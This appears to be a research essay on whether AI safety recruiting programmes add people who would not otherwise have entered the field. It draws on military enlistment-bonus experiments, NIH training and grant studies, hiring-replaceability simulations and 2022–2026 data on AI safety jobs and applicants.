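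Polich and colleagues calculated the cost of the $8,000 bonus for an average area, where about 71 high-quality people signed up each month. The larger bonus could add nearly three more, but the Army would also have to pay the extra $3,000 to everyone else who took a four-year contract in a qualifying job. With about 15 or 16 payments a month, the total is $46,500 a month, or about $16,000 for each extra recruit.

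They acknowledged that this figure is too low because it leaves out the people who moved into qualifying jobs and collected the bonus there. In their national projection, which includes those people, payments in those jobs rise from about $49 million a year to about $125 million, an increase of nearly $33,000 for each of the 2,300 extra recruits. Some of that money buys longer terms and more infantry, and the Army would save some smaller bonuses in the jobs that people left, so the cost of recruiting one more person is probably somewhat lower.

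The $125 million works out to an average cost of about $2,100 for each of the 58,600 high-quality recruits. The marginal cost, or the cost of one more recruit, is about 15 times higher because nearly all of them would have joined for the old bonus.

An experiment with 15,000 reservists in 1978 had a similar result. The government offered them $900 to stay for three more years or $1,800 for six. *Follow-up of Participants in the 1978 Selected Reserve Reenlistment Bonus Test* (Grissmer and Hiller, 1983) reports that the bonuses raised the share who stayed from 38.4% to 40.6%. About 19 in 20 of those who stayed would have done so without a bonus. Even if they had all taken the smaller bonus, each extra reservist would have cost about $16,600, not counting any benefit from longer commitments.

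Bonuses also looked expensive compared with the alternatives. The bonus experiment's data imply that the Army could have gained another high-quality recruit for about $5,400 by hiring more recruiters, or for about $6,000 by advertising more. These estimates are weaker because the experiment did not randomize recruiters or advertising. Polich and colleagues also left out the cost of training recruiters and the value of the work those soldiers would otherwise have done.

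We can roughly compare these figures with the average cost of all recruiting, which was just under $20,000 per person in 2003. Prices had nearly doubled since the experiment, so in 2003 money an extra recruit cost about $30,000 or more through bonuses and about $10,000 through recruiters. The marginal cost can therefore be well above or well below the average. RAND also later concluded that the return on the Army's recruiting resources depends most on how many people it is trying to recruit.

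AI Safety Camp's estimated cost per new researcher is an average, so it can at best help a donor decide whether to let the camp close. A donor paying for a larger camp needs to know what the additional places would achieve. Before MATS cut its stipend, it was, like the Army, paying the higher rate to many people who would have come for less.

### What recruiters do when quotas count

In the early 1980s, a typical Army recruiter had to sign up one high-quality and one low-quality person a month. Meeting the quota was essential for promotion, but beating it could lead to a higher quota later. If a bonus made it easier to find recruits, recruiters might work less.

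Polich and colleagues estimated that if 10% more high-quality people became willing to enlist and quotas stayed the same, recruiters would cut their effort by nearly 3%. The Army would then gain only about 7% more of these recruits. They also estimated that the $8,000 bonus would bring in 4.1% more recruits if recruiters worked as hard as before. With unchanged quotas, the gain would be about 3%.

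Recruiters kept working after their battalion reached its target, though their effort seems to have declined gradually. In battalions that missed their target for high-quality recruits, about 30% of recruiters still beat their own quotas, compared with about 40% in battalions far above target.

Quotas also affected whom recruiters tried to enlist. Recruiters could visit schools and career days to meet stronger candidates, or stay in the office and sign up people who walked in. Polich and colleagues estimated that enlisting a high-quality recruit took three to four times as much effort as enlisting a low-quality one. According to RAND, an earlier study of Army data by Dertouzos also found that quotas, and the rewards for meeting and beating them, played a critical role in enlistment.

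AI safety programmes have a similar choice, because someone who already wanted a safety career adds as much to a placement figure as someone who had never considered one, and is easier to place. A programme that needs a good figure for its next grant application therefore has a reason to choose the first person, even if it would make more difference to the second.

The Army partly solved this by setting separate quotas for different kinds of recruit. A funder could ask programmes to report separately on people who were already committed when they applied and people who were not, as BlueDot did for its 2022 course. But the Army could check recruits' diplomas and test scores, while a programme has to ask applicants about their intentions. If applicants learned that programmes preferred people who were not already committed, some would play down their interest.

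### The Navy's test of recruiters and advertising

The Navy began its own research in 1978 with a one-year experiment that varied both the number of recruiters and the amount of advertising. *The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* (Carroll, Rao and colleagues, 1985) reported that the number of recruiters had a significant effect on enlistment and that only some kinds of advertising worked. Enlistment also depended heavily on unemployment and on how urban an area was.

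CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, describes research from the late 1970s on how recruiters' effectiveness changed over a three-year posting. Recruiters started slowly and improved, stayed productive in the middle, then declined as they approached the end. University AI safety groups may have a similar problem, since their organisers graduate every few years and new ones have to learn the work.

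The Navy's marketing also increased the total number of people enlisting, so its gains did not all come at the expense of the other services. Polich and colleagues report a similar result from a 1981 experiment, in which education grants raised high-quality enlistment in the Army by 9% without harming the other services' recruiting. Their own bonus study counted only Army contracts, so some of the 4% who seemed to be new recruits might otherwise have joined the Marines. An AI safety organisation that raises its pay and receives more good applications would likewise need to check whether it drew the extra applicants from other safety organisations.

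After the experiment, the Navy moved advertising money to different media and began to reward recruiters partly according to their time in the job. It also started to judge recruiting by contracts signed instead of people who had arrived for service. These can be far apart in time, as an Army recruit could sign up for a training place up to a year ahead. Incentives can also change when people arrive without changing how many do. CNA studied how bonuses affect whether recruits for the Navy's nuclear jobs start in busy or quiet months. Moving a recruit from July to February may help a training school, but someone who looked only at February would think the bonus had produced an extra sailor.

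### Estimates that changed within two years

More recent RAND studies use statistical models instead of experiments. RAND's *A Revised Recruiting Resource Model for Achieving the Army Personnel Strategy* concluded that television advertising, and to a lesser extent recruiters, were more cost-effective than bonuses. It recommended that the Army spend 80% more on television, which could be up to ten times as beneficial as bonuses, according to *Army Should Focus More Recruiting Effort on TV Outreach Rather than Bonuses* (2023).

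Using data from 2019 to 2022, Calkins, Wenger and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An Integrated Model of Recruiting Resources* that the effect of broadcast and cable television advertising had fallen to almost nothing. They found that digital advertising, including streaming video, was now the cheapest way to gain recruits. Recruiters were less effective than in 2012 to 2018, and the researchers didn't know why or whether the change would last. They still thought the Army spent too much on bonuses.

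People's viewing habits had changed, but without an experiment it is hard to rule out that one of the models was wrong. In either case, the Army could not have told from its average cost per recruit whether television advertising was working, because that average includes the cost of the advertising even if it brings in nobody.

### How AI safety differs from the Army

An Army recruit signs a contract for two, three or four years, so a bonus can buy a known amount of service, whereas an AI safety fellow can leave the field as soon as the fellowship ends. Even in the Army, Polich and colleagues warned that people attracted by a bonus might be less committed and more likely to leave early, but their data could not show whether this was true.

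The extra $3,000 was worth about 7% of a new recruit's basic pay over four years. For an engineer earning $150,000 a year, the same share of four years' pay would be $42,000. A fellowship that offered applicants an extra few thousand dollars would test a much smaller incentive relative to pay.

The Army also had plenty of less qualified volunteers but too few high-quality ones. An extra high-quality recruit could therefore often improve the force without enlarging it, as an extra applicant can improve an oversubscribed fellowship. The Army could at least predict part of this benefit, since high school graduates were considerably more likely to complete their term.

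The greatest obstacle to copying these experiments is scale. The Army had tens of thousands of high-quality recruits a year, and even after two years it could barely detect an effect of 4 or 5%. Suppose funders chose 100 universities without an AI safety group, started groups at a random 50 of them, and followed the students for several years. If each university would otherwise produce two people who enter the field, we would expect 100 from each half. Even if students decided independently, the groups would have to bring in about 40 more people, a 40% rise, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Counting fellowship applications would give larger numbers and quicker results, but the qualifying jobs in the bonus experiment show that a rise in one place can hide a fall in another.

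## Research training, fellowships and grants in science

Science funders often keep records of the people they turn down, and researchers leave a trail of papers and grants. Economists can therefore compare successful and unsuccessful applicants decades later without running an experiment. Much of the evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

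### Doctors avoiding Vietnam

From 1953, NIH's Associate Training Program brought young doctors to Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research under its scientists. During the Vietnam War, when the military was drafting about two-thirds of each year's new doctors, a place on the programme counted as military service. About a fifth of eligible male medical students applied in 1963, and close to four-fifths may have been applying by 1971, although the later figure is anecdotal. Anthony Fauci, who later ran NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said he had gone to NIH essentially because he had no choice.

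The military draft made these applicants unusually useful to study, because many of them would not otherwise have considered research. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) traced 3,075 men whom NIH interviewed between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. The comparison became possible only in 2015, when an archivist found the index cards of the unsuccessful interviewees.

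NIH did not choose applicants at random, and attendees were more likely to have published already, to hold a PhD and to come from a medical school with a lot of research funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used characteristics like these to estimate each man's chance of attending. They then gave more weight to attendees who resembled rejected applicants and to rejected applicants who resembled attendees. After weighting, the two groups were alike in everything the researchers had recorded. A second set of weights adjusted for people who left research after training.

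| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 17 points |
| First job after training was in academia | 76% | 57% | 11 points |
| Average number of publications | 78 | 37 | 64% more after training |
| Joined the biomedical elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 77% higher odds |

The last row counts people who won a Nobel Prize, joined one of two national academies or received one of two prestigious research awards.

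If the 17-point effect applies to the average attendee, about 52 of every 69 attendees who went into research would have done so anyway, and the programme recruited the other 17, or about one in four. Azoulay and colleagues report that attendees were twice as likely to choose research, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. They also conclude that a programme can turn people who mostly would not have had scientific careers into leading researchers. That may be true of many of the 17, but nearly half of the men who missed out on the programme also began their careers in research.

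The programme did more than speed up entry into research. The share of attendees in research fell from 69% in their first job to 52% in their last, but the programme's estimated effect was about as large at the end of their careers as at the beginning.

### Could the interviewers spot future scientists?

The weighting can't correct for anything the interviewers noticed that isn't in the index cards or other records. If the interviewers could recognise a future scientist in conversation, some of the 17 points would be a selection effect.

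Azoulay and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that interviewers could identify the most promising applicants. The effect on publications was at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, whom interviewers had little evidence to judge by. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his literature degree had helped him get in more than his interest in hormones, because his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. When a new law forced a Texas medical school to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviewing them, those students did as well as the others.

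The interviewers favoured people with publications, so their choices were not random. Adjusting for recorded differences cut the estimated effects on research output by 25 to 50%, and better records might have cut them further. Azoulay and colleagues hoped to use the draft lottery, which assigned priority by birthday, as a natural experiment, but medical students had already deferred their service and a man's lottery number did not affect whether he attended.

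Men who stayed for three years were 26 percentage points more likely to start in research than those who never attended, compared with 17 points for men who stayed for two. This suggests that the training mattered, but selection may explain part of the difference. By the end of the second year the supervisors knew who was good at research, and the keenest trainees probably wanted to stay.

The 17 points measure the advantage of training at NIH over the alternatives, not over no training. Attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall than the other men, many of whom learned research at ordinary teaching hospitals.

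The programme may also have had effects through the people its alumni trained. On average, attendees trained 0.76 scientists who later won a major NIH grant, compared with 0.21 for the others. These are raw averages, so selection explains part of the gap. Still, they are among the few long-term data on the multiplier effect that Bergal describes.

AI safety fellowships usually last months rather than years, and they have no military draft supplying a generation of talented people with few alternatives. Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about drawing lessons because of the draft, but they suggest that it helped to train people early, in large cohorts, and to let them choose their own problems.

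Research programmes for undergraduates reach people even earlier. *Broadening participation* describes a 20-year follow-up of students in two American programmes that offered research experience, mentoring and money. Participants were substantially more likely to complete a PhD than similar non-participants, even after adjusting for grades and for how much they had wanted a scientific career. The researchers matched the two groups on 11 characteristics but acknowledge that others could have affected both who joined and who finished a PhD.

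### Funding people who are already in science

The effects are smaller when the applicants have already chosen research. Two 2011 papers by Jacob and Lefgren study NIH funding. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* covers everyone who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000, and *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* does the same for NIH's standard research grants, which go to more established scientists. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compares winners of a National Science Foundation fellowship for graduate students with applicants who received an honourable mention but no money.

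| Award | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| NIH postdoctoral fellowship | Publications over five years | 1 more (20%) |
| NIH standard grant, about $1.7 million | Publications over five years | 1 more (7%) |
| Graduate fellowship | Completed a PhD | 2.5 points |
| Graduate fellowship | First job was a postdoctoral fellowship | 5.7 points |
| Graduate fellowship | First job was in academic research | 4.3 points |

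Publishing more does not necessarily make a postdoc more likely to stay in research, but the evidence on staying is also positive. According to NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018), a summary of work by Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, NIH fellowships increased the number of postdocs who later won an NIH grant.

Jacob and Lefgren found similar results in both studies whether they used a cutoff or a broader statistical comparison of winners and losers. In an earlier version of the work on standard grants, they suggested that the effects were small because researchers who lose one grant often find another. If so, a near-miss study would be misleading about what research funding achieves as a whole. If NIH turns down a scientist who then wins money from a charity, her output hardly changes, but the charity has less for other scientists. The study would compare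 her with the NIH winner and miss the scientist who went unfunded because the charity's money went to her.

The graduate fellowship was worth $138,000 in 2021. With 4.3 extra academic researchers for every 100 fellows, that works out to about $3.2 million per extra researcher. The true cost is lower because universities would otherwise have paid many of the fellows as research or teaching assistants, and because the fellowship also increased publications.

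The comparison group may also have benefited from its honourable mentions, since students can list them on a CV. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that the award had a weaker effect on the strongest performers, although it still increased how often other researchers cited them. If AI safety fellowships work the same way, Thomas-Walters would be right that the most impressive applicants need them least.

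Money alone may do little for founders too. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee used admission cutoffs to study Start-Up Chile, a government-backed accelerator that gives new companies funding and office space and teaches some of their founders how to run a business. The researchers found that companies did significantly better when they also received the teaching, but found no evidence that funding and office space helped by themselves. They measured how well the companies did, so the study doesn't show whether the accelerator led anyone to become a founder. The results suggest that evaluators should test the parts of a programme separately. An AI safety fellowship that provides a stipend, an office and a mentor might get most of its effect from the mentor.

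### Do people give up after losing?

Losing a grant can change what a researcher does next. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared Dutch researchers just above and just below the funding line for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants. Sociologists call this advantage from early success the Matthew effect.

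Researchers later repeated the comparison with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. Most programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated one from scores and decisions, then compared the five applicants closest above it with the five closest below.

Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early-career grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the estimated effect of winning was about 3 percentage points. This suggests that selection, rather than the grant itself, accounted for roughly three-quarters of the 11-point gap. The 3-point estimate is uncertain, with about a 9% probability that early funding did not help at all.

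The effect varied between funders. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners later won another grant, compared with 14% of narrow losers. At Canada's main health research funder, 50% of narrow losers later won another grant, compared with 38% of narrow winners, though the gap could easily be chance. The Canadian funder offers bridge grants to strong applicants who just miss out, which may partly explain this.

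Previous winners applied more often, but reviewers did not seem to favour them. Five years later, an estimated 36% of funded applicants of average quality would have applied again, compared with 29% of unfunded ones. The data covered only applications to the same funder, so applicants who moved abroad or found money elsewhere would look the same as those who had given up.

If rejection discourages AI safety applicants too, a fellowship could cheaply add people to the field by encouraging its strongest rejected applicants to apply again, though many applicants MATS turns down already apply again.

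Wang and colleagues (2019) found that scientists who narrowly lost an early grant but kept going later wrote higher-impact papers than narrow winners did, which might suggest that the failure helped them. The data from the six funders at first seem to show the same pattern. Among applicants near the funding cutoff who applied again, the losers' papers between the two applications received about 6.4 times as many citations as the average paper in their field, compared with 3.9 times for the winners' papers.

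But the comparison leaves out everyone who didn't reapply. Among all applicants near the cutoff, winners and losers received about the same number of citations after the first decision. The most likely explanation is that losers reapplied mainly if their work was going well, while winners reapplied more or less regardless of how theirs was going. An AI safety fellowship would make the same mistake if it compared its alumni only with rejected applicants who were still in the field, because the weaker ones would have left and the rejected group would look stronger than it was.

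### Why the estimates differ so much

Weighting by recorded characteristics left about three-quarters of the gap in research jobs between NIH trainees and the men who missed out. Comparing only applicants near the funding line left about a quarter of the gap in later grants. One explanation is that the programmes had different effects. Two years in a leading laboratory may change a young doctor, who can easily return to treating patients, more than a grant changes someone who already has a research career.

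The other explanation is that the methods differed. Recorded characteristics may miss much of what separates winners from losers, so weighting may attribute some of the effect of selection to training. Near-miss studies largely avoid this problem, but they leave out the strongest winners, for whom the effect may differ. The NIH training study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody recorded interview scores that would identify the men who only just missed a place.

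### Moving established scientists to a new topic

An experienced biologist or computer scientist who moves into AI safety already knows how to do research but has to give up a topic they are expert in. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when NIH set aside funding for particular topics and invited applications. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to persuade a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic. He also found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be worth paying, because the scientists who pursue them tend to be more productive.

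The measure concerns which topics scientists work on, so it doesn't depend on whether they would have stayed in research. This makes it a better guide than the fellowship studies to what AI safety funders can expect from senior recruits, nearly all of whom will remain scientists anyway. If even small changes of topic are expensive, a funder who announces grants for AI safety will mostly attract people whose work is already close to it. A specialist in machine learning security might need only a modest grant to move into AI safety, but might have moved anyway. A chemist would need a much larger grant, but her move would be easier to credit to the funder.

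Early training seems to be a cheaper way to influence what scientists work on. About 20% of the NIH trainees' later papers were basic research with no direct link to a disease, compared with 11% for the men who missed out, and the difference remained after weighting. Most of the trainees had no established topic to abandon when they arrived, and what they learned in Bethesda shaped their work for decades. An established scientist who takes a targeted grant, by contrast, can return to the old topic when the money runs out.

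## Whether the job would have been filled anyway

The studies of teachers and scientists can't show whether someone equally good would have done the same work. Employers know more about this because they have seen the other candidates.

Employers often report that hundreds of people apply for a post, but also that losing their first choice would be a serious setback. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) simulates applicant pools to find out when both can be true.

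### How good is the runner-up?

The answer depends on how much ability varies among the best applicants. Height roughly follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. Academic citations are closer to log-normal, which has a heavy tail, so most researchers have few citations and some have tens of thousands.

The table gives an invented example in which the middle applicant produces 100 units of work a year. In the thin-tailed case, each extra standard deviation of ability adds 20 units. In the heavy-tailed case, it multiplies output by about 2.7. The figures are typical values for the best applicant and the runner-up.

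| Applicants | Thin tails: best, runner-up | Gap | Heavy tails: best, runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 131, 120 | 11 | 470, 270 | 200 |
| 100 | 150, 143 | 7 | 1,230, 860 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 165, 159 | 6 | 2,560, 1,920 | 640 |

If the output of 100 applicants has a thin-tailed distribution, an employer who loses the first choice and hires the runner-up loses about 5% of the work. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the employer loses 30%. With more applicants, the absolute gap between the top two narrows in the thin-tailed case and widens in the heavy-tailed one, which is why 80,000 Hours concluded that a crowded hiring round can make the best candidate harder to replace. But even in the heavy-tailed case, the runner-up's output rises as a share of the best applicant's, from a little under 60% to 75%.

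In the simulation, the gap stayed about the same size regardless of the number of applicants when one standard deviation multiplied output by about 1.5. The author suspected that variation in research is high, but acknowledged that citations probably exaggerate it and that some evidence points to a normal distribution even in complex jobs like medicine. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* also warned against assuming heavy tails, because a log-normal distribution with little variation looks almost exactly like a normal one.

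The heavy-tailed result also applies only to the single best applicant. For an organisation that hires ten people at once, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh applicants, which in the log-normal simulation was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. The relevant gap is also smaller for an organisation that hires one person at a time but grows faster than its pool of applicants. Employers also misjudge applicants, and the gaps shrank when the simulation included assessment errors.

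In a survey from the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of effective altruism organisations, respondents valued the gap between their first- and second-choice candidates at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. One reader calculated that, if these answers are taken literally, the first choice working about two-thirds of the time would be as valuable as the second working full-time. That ratio is close to the one in the heavy-tailed case with 100 applicants. The reader thought the true gap was probably much smaller, especially for junior posts.

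### Applicants and vacancies

*Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* is a first-hand account of applying for about 25 jobs connected to effective altruism. It reports that each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200. Nick (2026) argued in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that competition like this makes it look as if the important jobs already have enough talent. Someone who had run several hiring rounds at Apollo Research also wrote that there were far more good applicants than positions.

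Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and concluded that the field has strong programmes for junior researchers. Her review gives the estimate, which Thomas-Walters cited, of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026. She also analysed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours had advertised in the three years to March 2026. About 1,570 of them called for research skills. That is about 520 a year, or roughly one job for every four or five fellows.

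The true ratio is probably less extreme, because employers fill some posts without advertising them, one advertisement can cover several hires, and one person can do several fellowships. But few posts are open at any one time. In June 2026, a small public tracker, *Coverage roster*, listed 69 open roles at eight organisations, including 24 at the research company Goodfire and 3 at METR, which tests AI models. Not all of these would suit a researcher.

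The field can still be short of people who can supervise the fellows. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, mostly about technical work, and they described a shortage of senior researchers who can manage others. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising candidates even when they have the money to hire them. Internal limits on staff numbers kept some larger organisations from growing, although they had the capacity.

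If the interviewees are right, another junior researcher who needs supervision mostly competes for a fixed number of places, while a senior researcher creates new ones. The evidence is the interviewees' impressions, which MATS summarised without counting answers. MATS also has a stake in the findings because it trains researchers, though a shortage of senior people isn't an especially convenient result for a programme whose fellows are mostly junior.

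The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI tools. Juniors often accept poorly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. If this prediction is right, junior recruits will become easier to replace, unless they quickly learn to work independently.

### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

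In April 2026, Kairos argued that the field's largest talent gap had shifted from research to generalists, who run programmes, manage projects, recruit staff and support leaders. According to Kairos, research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety. It counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, which would train around 300 people in 2026.

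This suggests that we can learn little about replaceability from the number of applicants. If 300 people apply and only one can do the job, that person is as hard to replace as a sole applicant. Kairos based its claim on its own hiring, stories from its network and conversations with about 30 leaders. It was also announcing a residency for generalists, so it had an interest in the conclusion, although it may have started the residency because it believed the claim.

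Żurek reached a similar view, partly from unpublished interviews. She found that experienced heads of operations are particularly scarce, and that an organisation may be unable to grow without one. She also reported that only an estimated 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that they miss promising opportunities for lack of time. Some foundations have still managed to hire. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled.

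Moving a senior person into one of these jobs can leave another hard-to-fill post empty. A grantmaker told Żurek that this is one reason foundations often hire young people and train them.

How hard a job is to fill also depends on what the employer requires. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced "fieldbuilders", who recruit and organise people, outside AI safety and effective altruism. She told one reader that such people exist but are hard to search for, because their job titles probably don't mention fieldbuilding. Another commenter objected that environmental, labour and civil rights movements employ tens of thousands of people in such work, and suggested that employers were looking in the wrong places. If an outsider could learn enough about AI safety in three months, the job is easier to fill than the number of qualified applicants suggests.

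Kairos's claim is consistent with strong researchers remaining scarce. Kairos described the supply problem as far from solved, and thought that returns had fallen mainly outside the top tenth of research talent. Żurek found that many research fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants and still don't fill all their places. Either they can't find enough suitable people, or their selection is too poor to recognise them.

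A funder therefore can't apply the same discount to every recruit. A typical fellow who gets a junior research post has probably displaced someone similar, often from another fellowship. An exceptional researcher, a manager or a security engineer is likely to add much more. Żurek reported that nearly half of the posts at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, which few safety programmes teach. She had little evidence on policy work but found signs of demand for people who understand both technology and government.

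### People the employer had not found

80,000 Hours has some evidence about individual hires from a headhunting service it has run since 2023, which sends employers lists of promising candidates. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported 15 cases that year in which its search led someone to take a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". In each case, the employer had not been considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied in any other way.

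This is better evidence than a placement figure, since the employer would probably not have hired that person without the service. But it doesn't show that the post would have stayed empty, because an employer who had never heard of the successful candidate might still have had a good runner-up from its own advertisement.

80,000 Hours had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements they had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 searches. It may not have heard about others, and some searches were recent. For the remaining searches, it would help to know how often the employer hired someone else and how often it hired nobody. 80,000 Hours also reported that it was limited mainly by the number of high-impact roles, not by its capacity to produce lists.

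According to De Santis, the service helped to place more than 40 people between 2025 and summer 2026. About half of the people hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database, which now has more than 16,000 candidates. Employers evidently have other ways to find people, which makes it less likely that a post would stay empty without the service.

A job board gives even weaker evidence of this kind, because anyone can answer an advertisement. 80,000 Hours attributed around 181 new placements to its job board in its *Half-year update* for late 2025, after surveying 91 organisations. Someone who found a job there may have been one of many suitable applicants, several of them from the same board.

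### Founders create posts

A founder's counterfactual impact depends mainly on whether someone else would have started a similar organisation, and on where the money and staff of the founder's organisation would otherwise have gone. The runner-up matters less, because no employer was trying to fill the founder's job.

Suppose a founder creates ten posts, including her own, with a grant that would otherwise have paid for four posts elsewhere in AI safety. Three of her staff left safety jobs that their old employers can't refill, so the field gains only three filled posts. If her staff had come from outside the field and the grant would otherwise have gone unspent, the field would gain all ten. The new work may also be more valuable than the work it replaced, as when a new organisation starts on a problem nobody else was studying.

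New posts can appear quickly. Kairos, for example, grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time it announced its $50 million grant, and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. But it is hiring experienced generalists, whom it considers scarce, so some of its new staff may leave gaps elsewhere. It also plans to open an incubator in early 2027, mainly for people who want to start non-technical projects.

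It is unclear whether the field lacks founders. Żurek found no solid evidence that it does, and guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, of which perhaps only a few have much impact. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. New organisations usually need credibility to win funding, and people mostly gain it through research programmes, so someone good at running things but not at research may never get the chance to start one. A programme that helped such a person do so could have a large effect without increasing the number of people hired.

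### Alumni who join AI companies

Most disputes about replaceability concern how much good a recruit does, but when the recruit joins an AI company, people also disagree about whether they do good or harm.

One commenter on Kairos's announcement asked how it would stop its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. A university group organiser replied that safety is much more neglected than capabilities work (making AI more powerful), so training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile. The organiser thought Kairos did much better than that.

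The ratio doesn't settle the matter. In a hypothetical field with 9,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 100 to each increases the first group by about 1% and the second by 10%. That looks good if safety research only makes AI safer. But the commenter imagined that companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers to keep up their pace. High salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities work, so safety researchers could be the bottleneck, and each extra one would then let a company move faster.

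If an equally good person would otherwise have taken an alumnus's job, the alumnus does little harm or good by taking it. Defenders of these programmes therefore need evidence for each kind of job before they claim that alumni are hard to replace on safety teams but easy to replace on capabilities teams. That may be true, since capabilities teams have far more qualified applicants.

MATS's interviews provide a little evidence on whether someone else would have filled the job. AI companies mostly choose their own engineers, who already know the systems, for jobs building safety methods into products. Outside recruits have a better chance of joining safety research teams, especially if they have expertise in a specific area, such as testing language models. An outsider who gets one of the product jobs has therefore probably displaced an existing employee, who may go back to capabilities work.

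One critic argued that the companies' money had pushed MATS towards people with general machine learning skills, many of whom couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone from MATS denied this, saying that measures of fellows' technical ability had consistently risen and that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run experiments. If the critic were right, more alumni would probably move to capabilities teams, though the number who have done so is a better test than how well they can explain AI risk.

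### What to ask when someone accepts a job

Thomas-Walters has seen no public test of whether AI safety lacks people or lacks the capacity to employ them. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this person had not applied. An answer can be converted into extra work. Suppose a recruit stays for two years:

| What the employer would have done | Extra work from the recruit |
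|---|---|
| Left the post empty | 2 years |
| Hired someone equally good six months later | 0.5 years |
| Hired a runner-up who does 80% as much | 0.4 years |
| Hired an equally good runner-up at once | None |

A survey like this needs far fewer people than a trial of a fellowship. With 200 answers, the estimated share of employers who would have left the post empty would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, if the respondents were typical. For each kind of job, employers could also record how long posts stay open, how often they advertise again and why searches fail.

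Managers may overstate the gap between their first choice and the runner-up, since they have just argued for their choice and know little about how the runner-up would have performed. Asking them to rate the finalists before they make an offer would help. Employers could also check managers' answers using cases where the first choice declined. They could record whether they then hired the runner-up, searched again or gave up, and compare how first and second choices are doing a year later. If second choices do about as well, managers' estimates of the gap are too high.

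A question in the same survey about whether the employer created the post for this person would identify some of the jobs that founders and unusually good candidates create. The survey could not show what the runner-up did next. To find out, a programme would have to ask the runner-up or, with their consent, look them up in a shared record of applicants such as the one Kairos is building.

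## Whether public attention to AI risk since 2023 has made outreach less necessary

Much of the evidence on how people enter AI safety describes those who found the field before 2023, when few outsiders had heard of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Students who would once have needed a reading group to learn that serious people worried about AI could now learn it from the news. If more people find the field unaided, more of each programme's alumni would have entered it anyway, and the programme seems to add less.

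Public attention to AI risk since 2023 has made some outreach programmes less necessary, but not all. The effect on a programme depends on how many people were already entering the field unaided and on what the programme does for them.

### Growth in staff and applicants

By one count, AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from about 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500. The count is rough. It misses university researchers who don't describe their work as safety, and it lists 10 technical staff at one centre where a researcher thought there were 18.

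The timing only partly fits the idea that public attention caused the field's growth. Technical staff numbers began to climb quickly around 2020, before ChatGPT. Non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023, partly because governments started hiring. Of the 190 or so people at non-technical organisations founded since then, 85 work at the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. Public concern may therefore have increased the number of jobs as well as the number of applicants.

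Applications have grown faster than staff. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives these totals:

| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants at doctoral level |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 8% |

Applications to MATS rose by 23% from one summer round to the next, and then by 52%. For summer 2026, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with one central admissions process, which may have changed who applied. The sudden fall in doctoral applicants that round is hard to interpret because the figures omit education level for a quarter of the pool. Over the four earlier rounds, the pool grew and became more educated.

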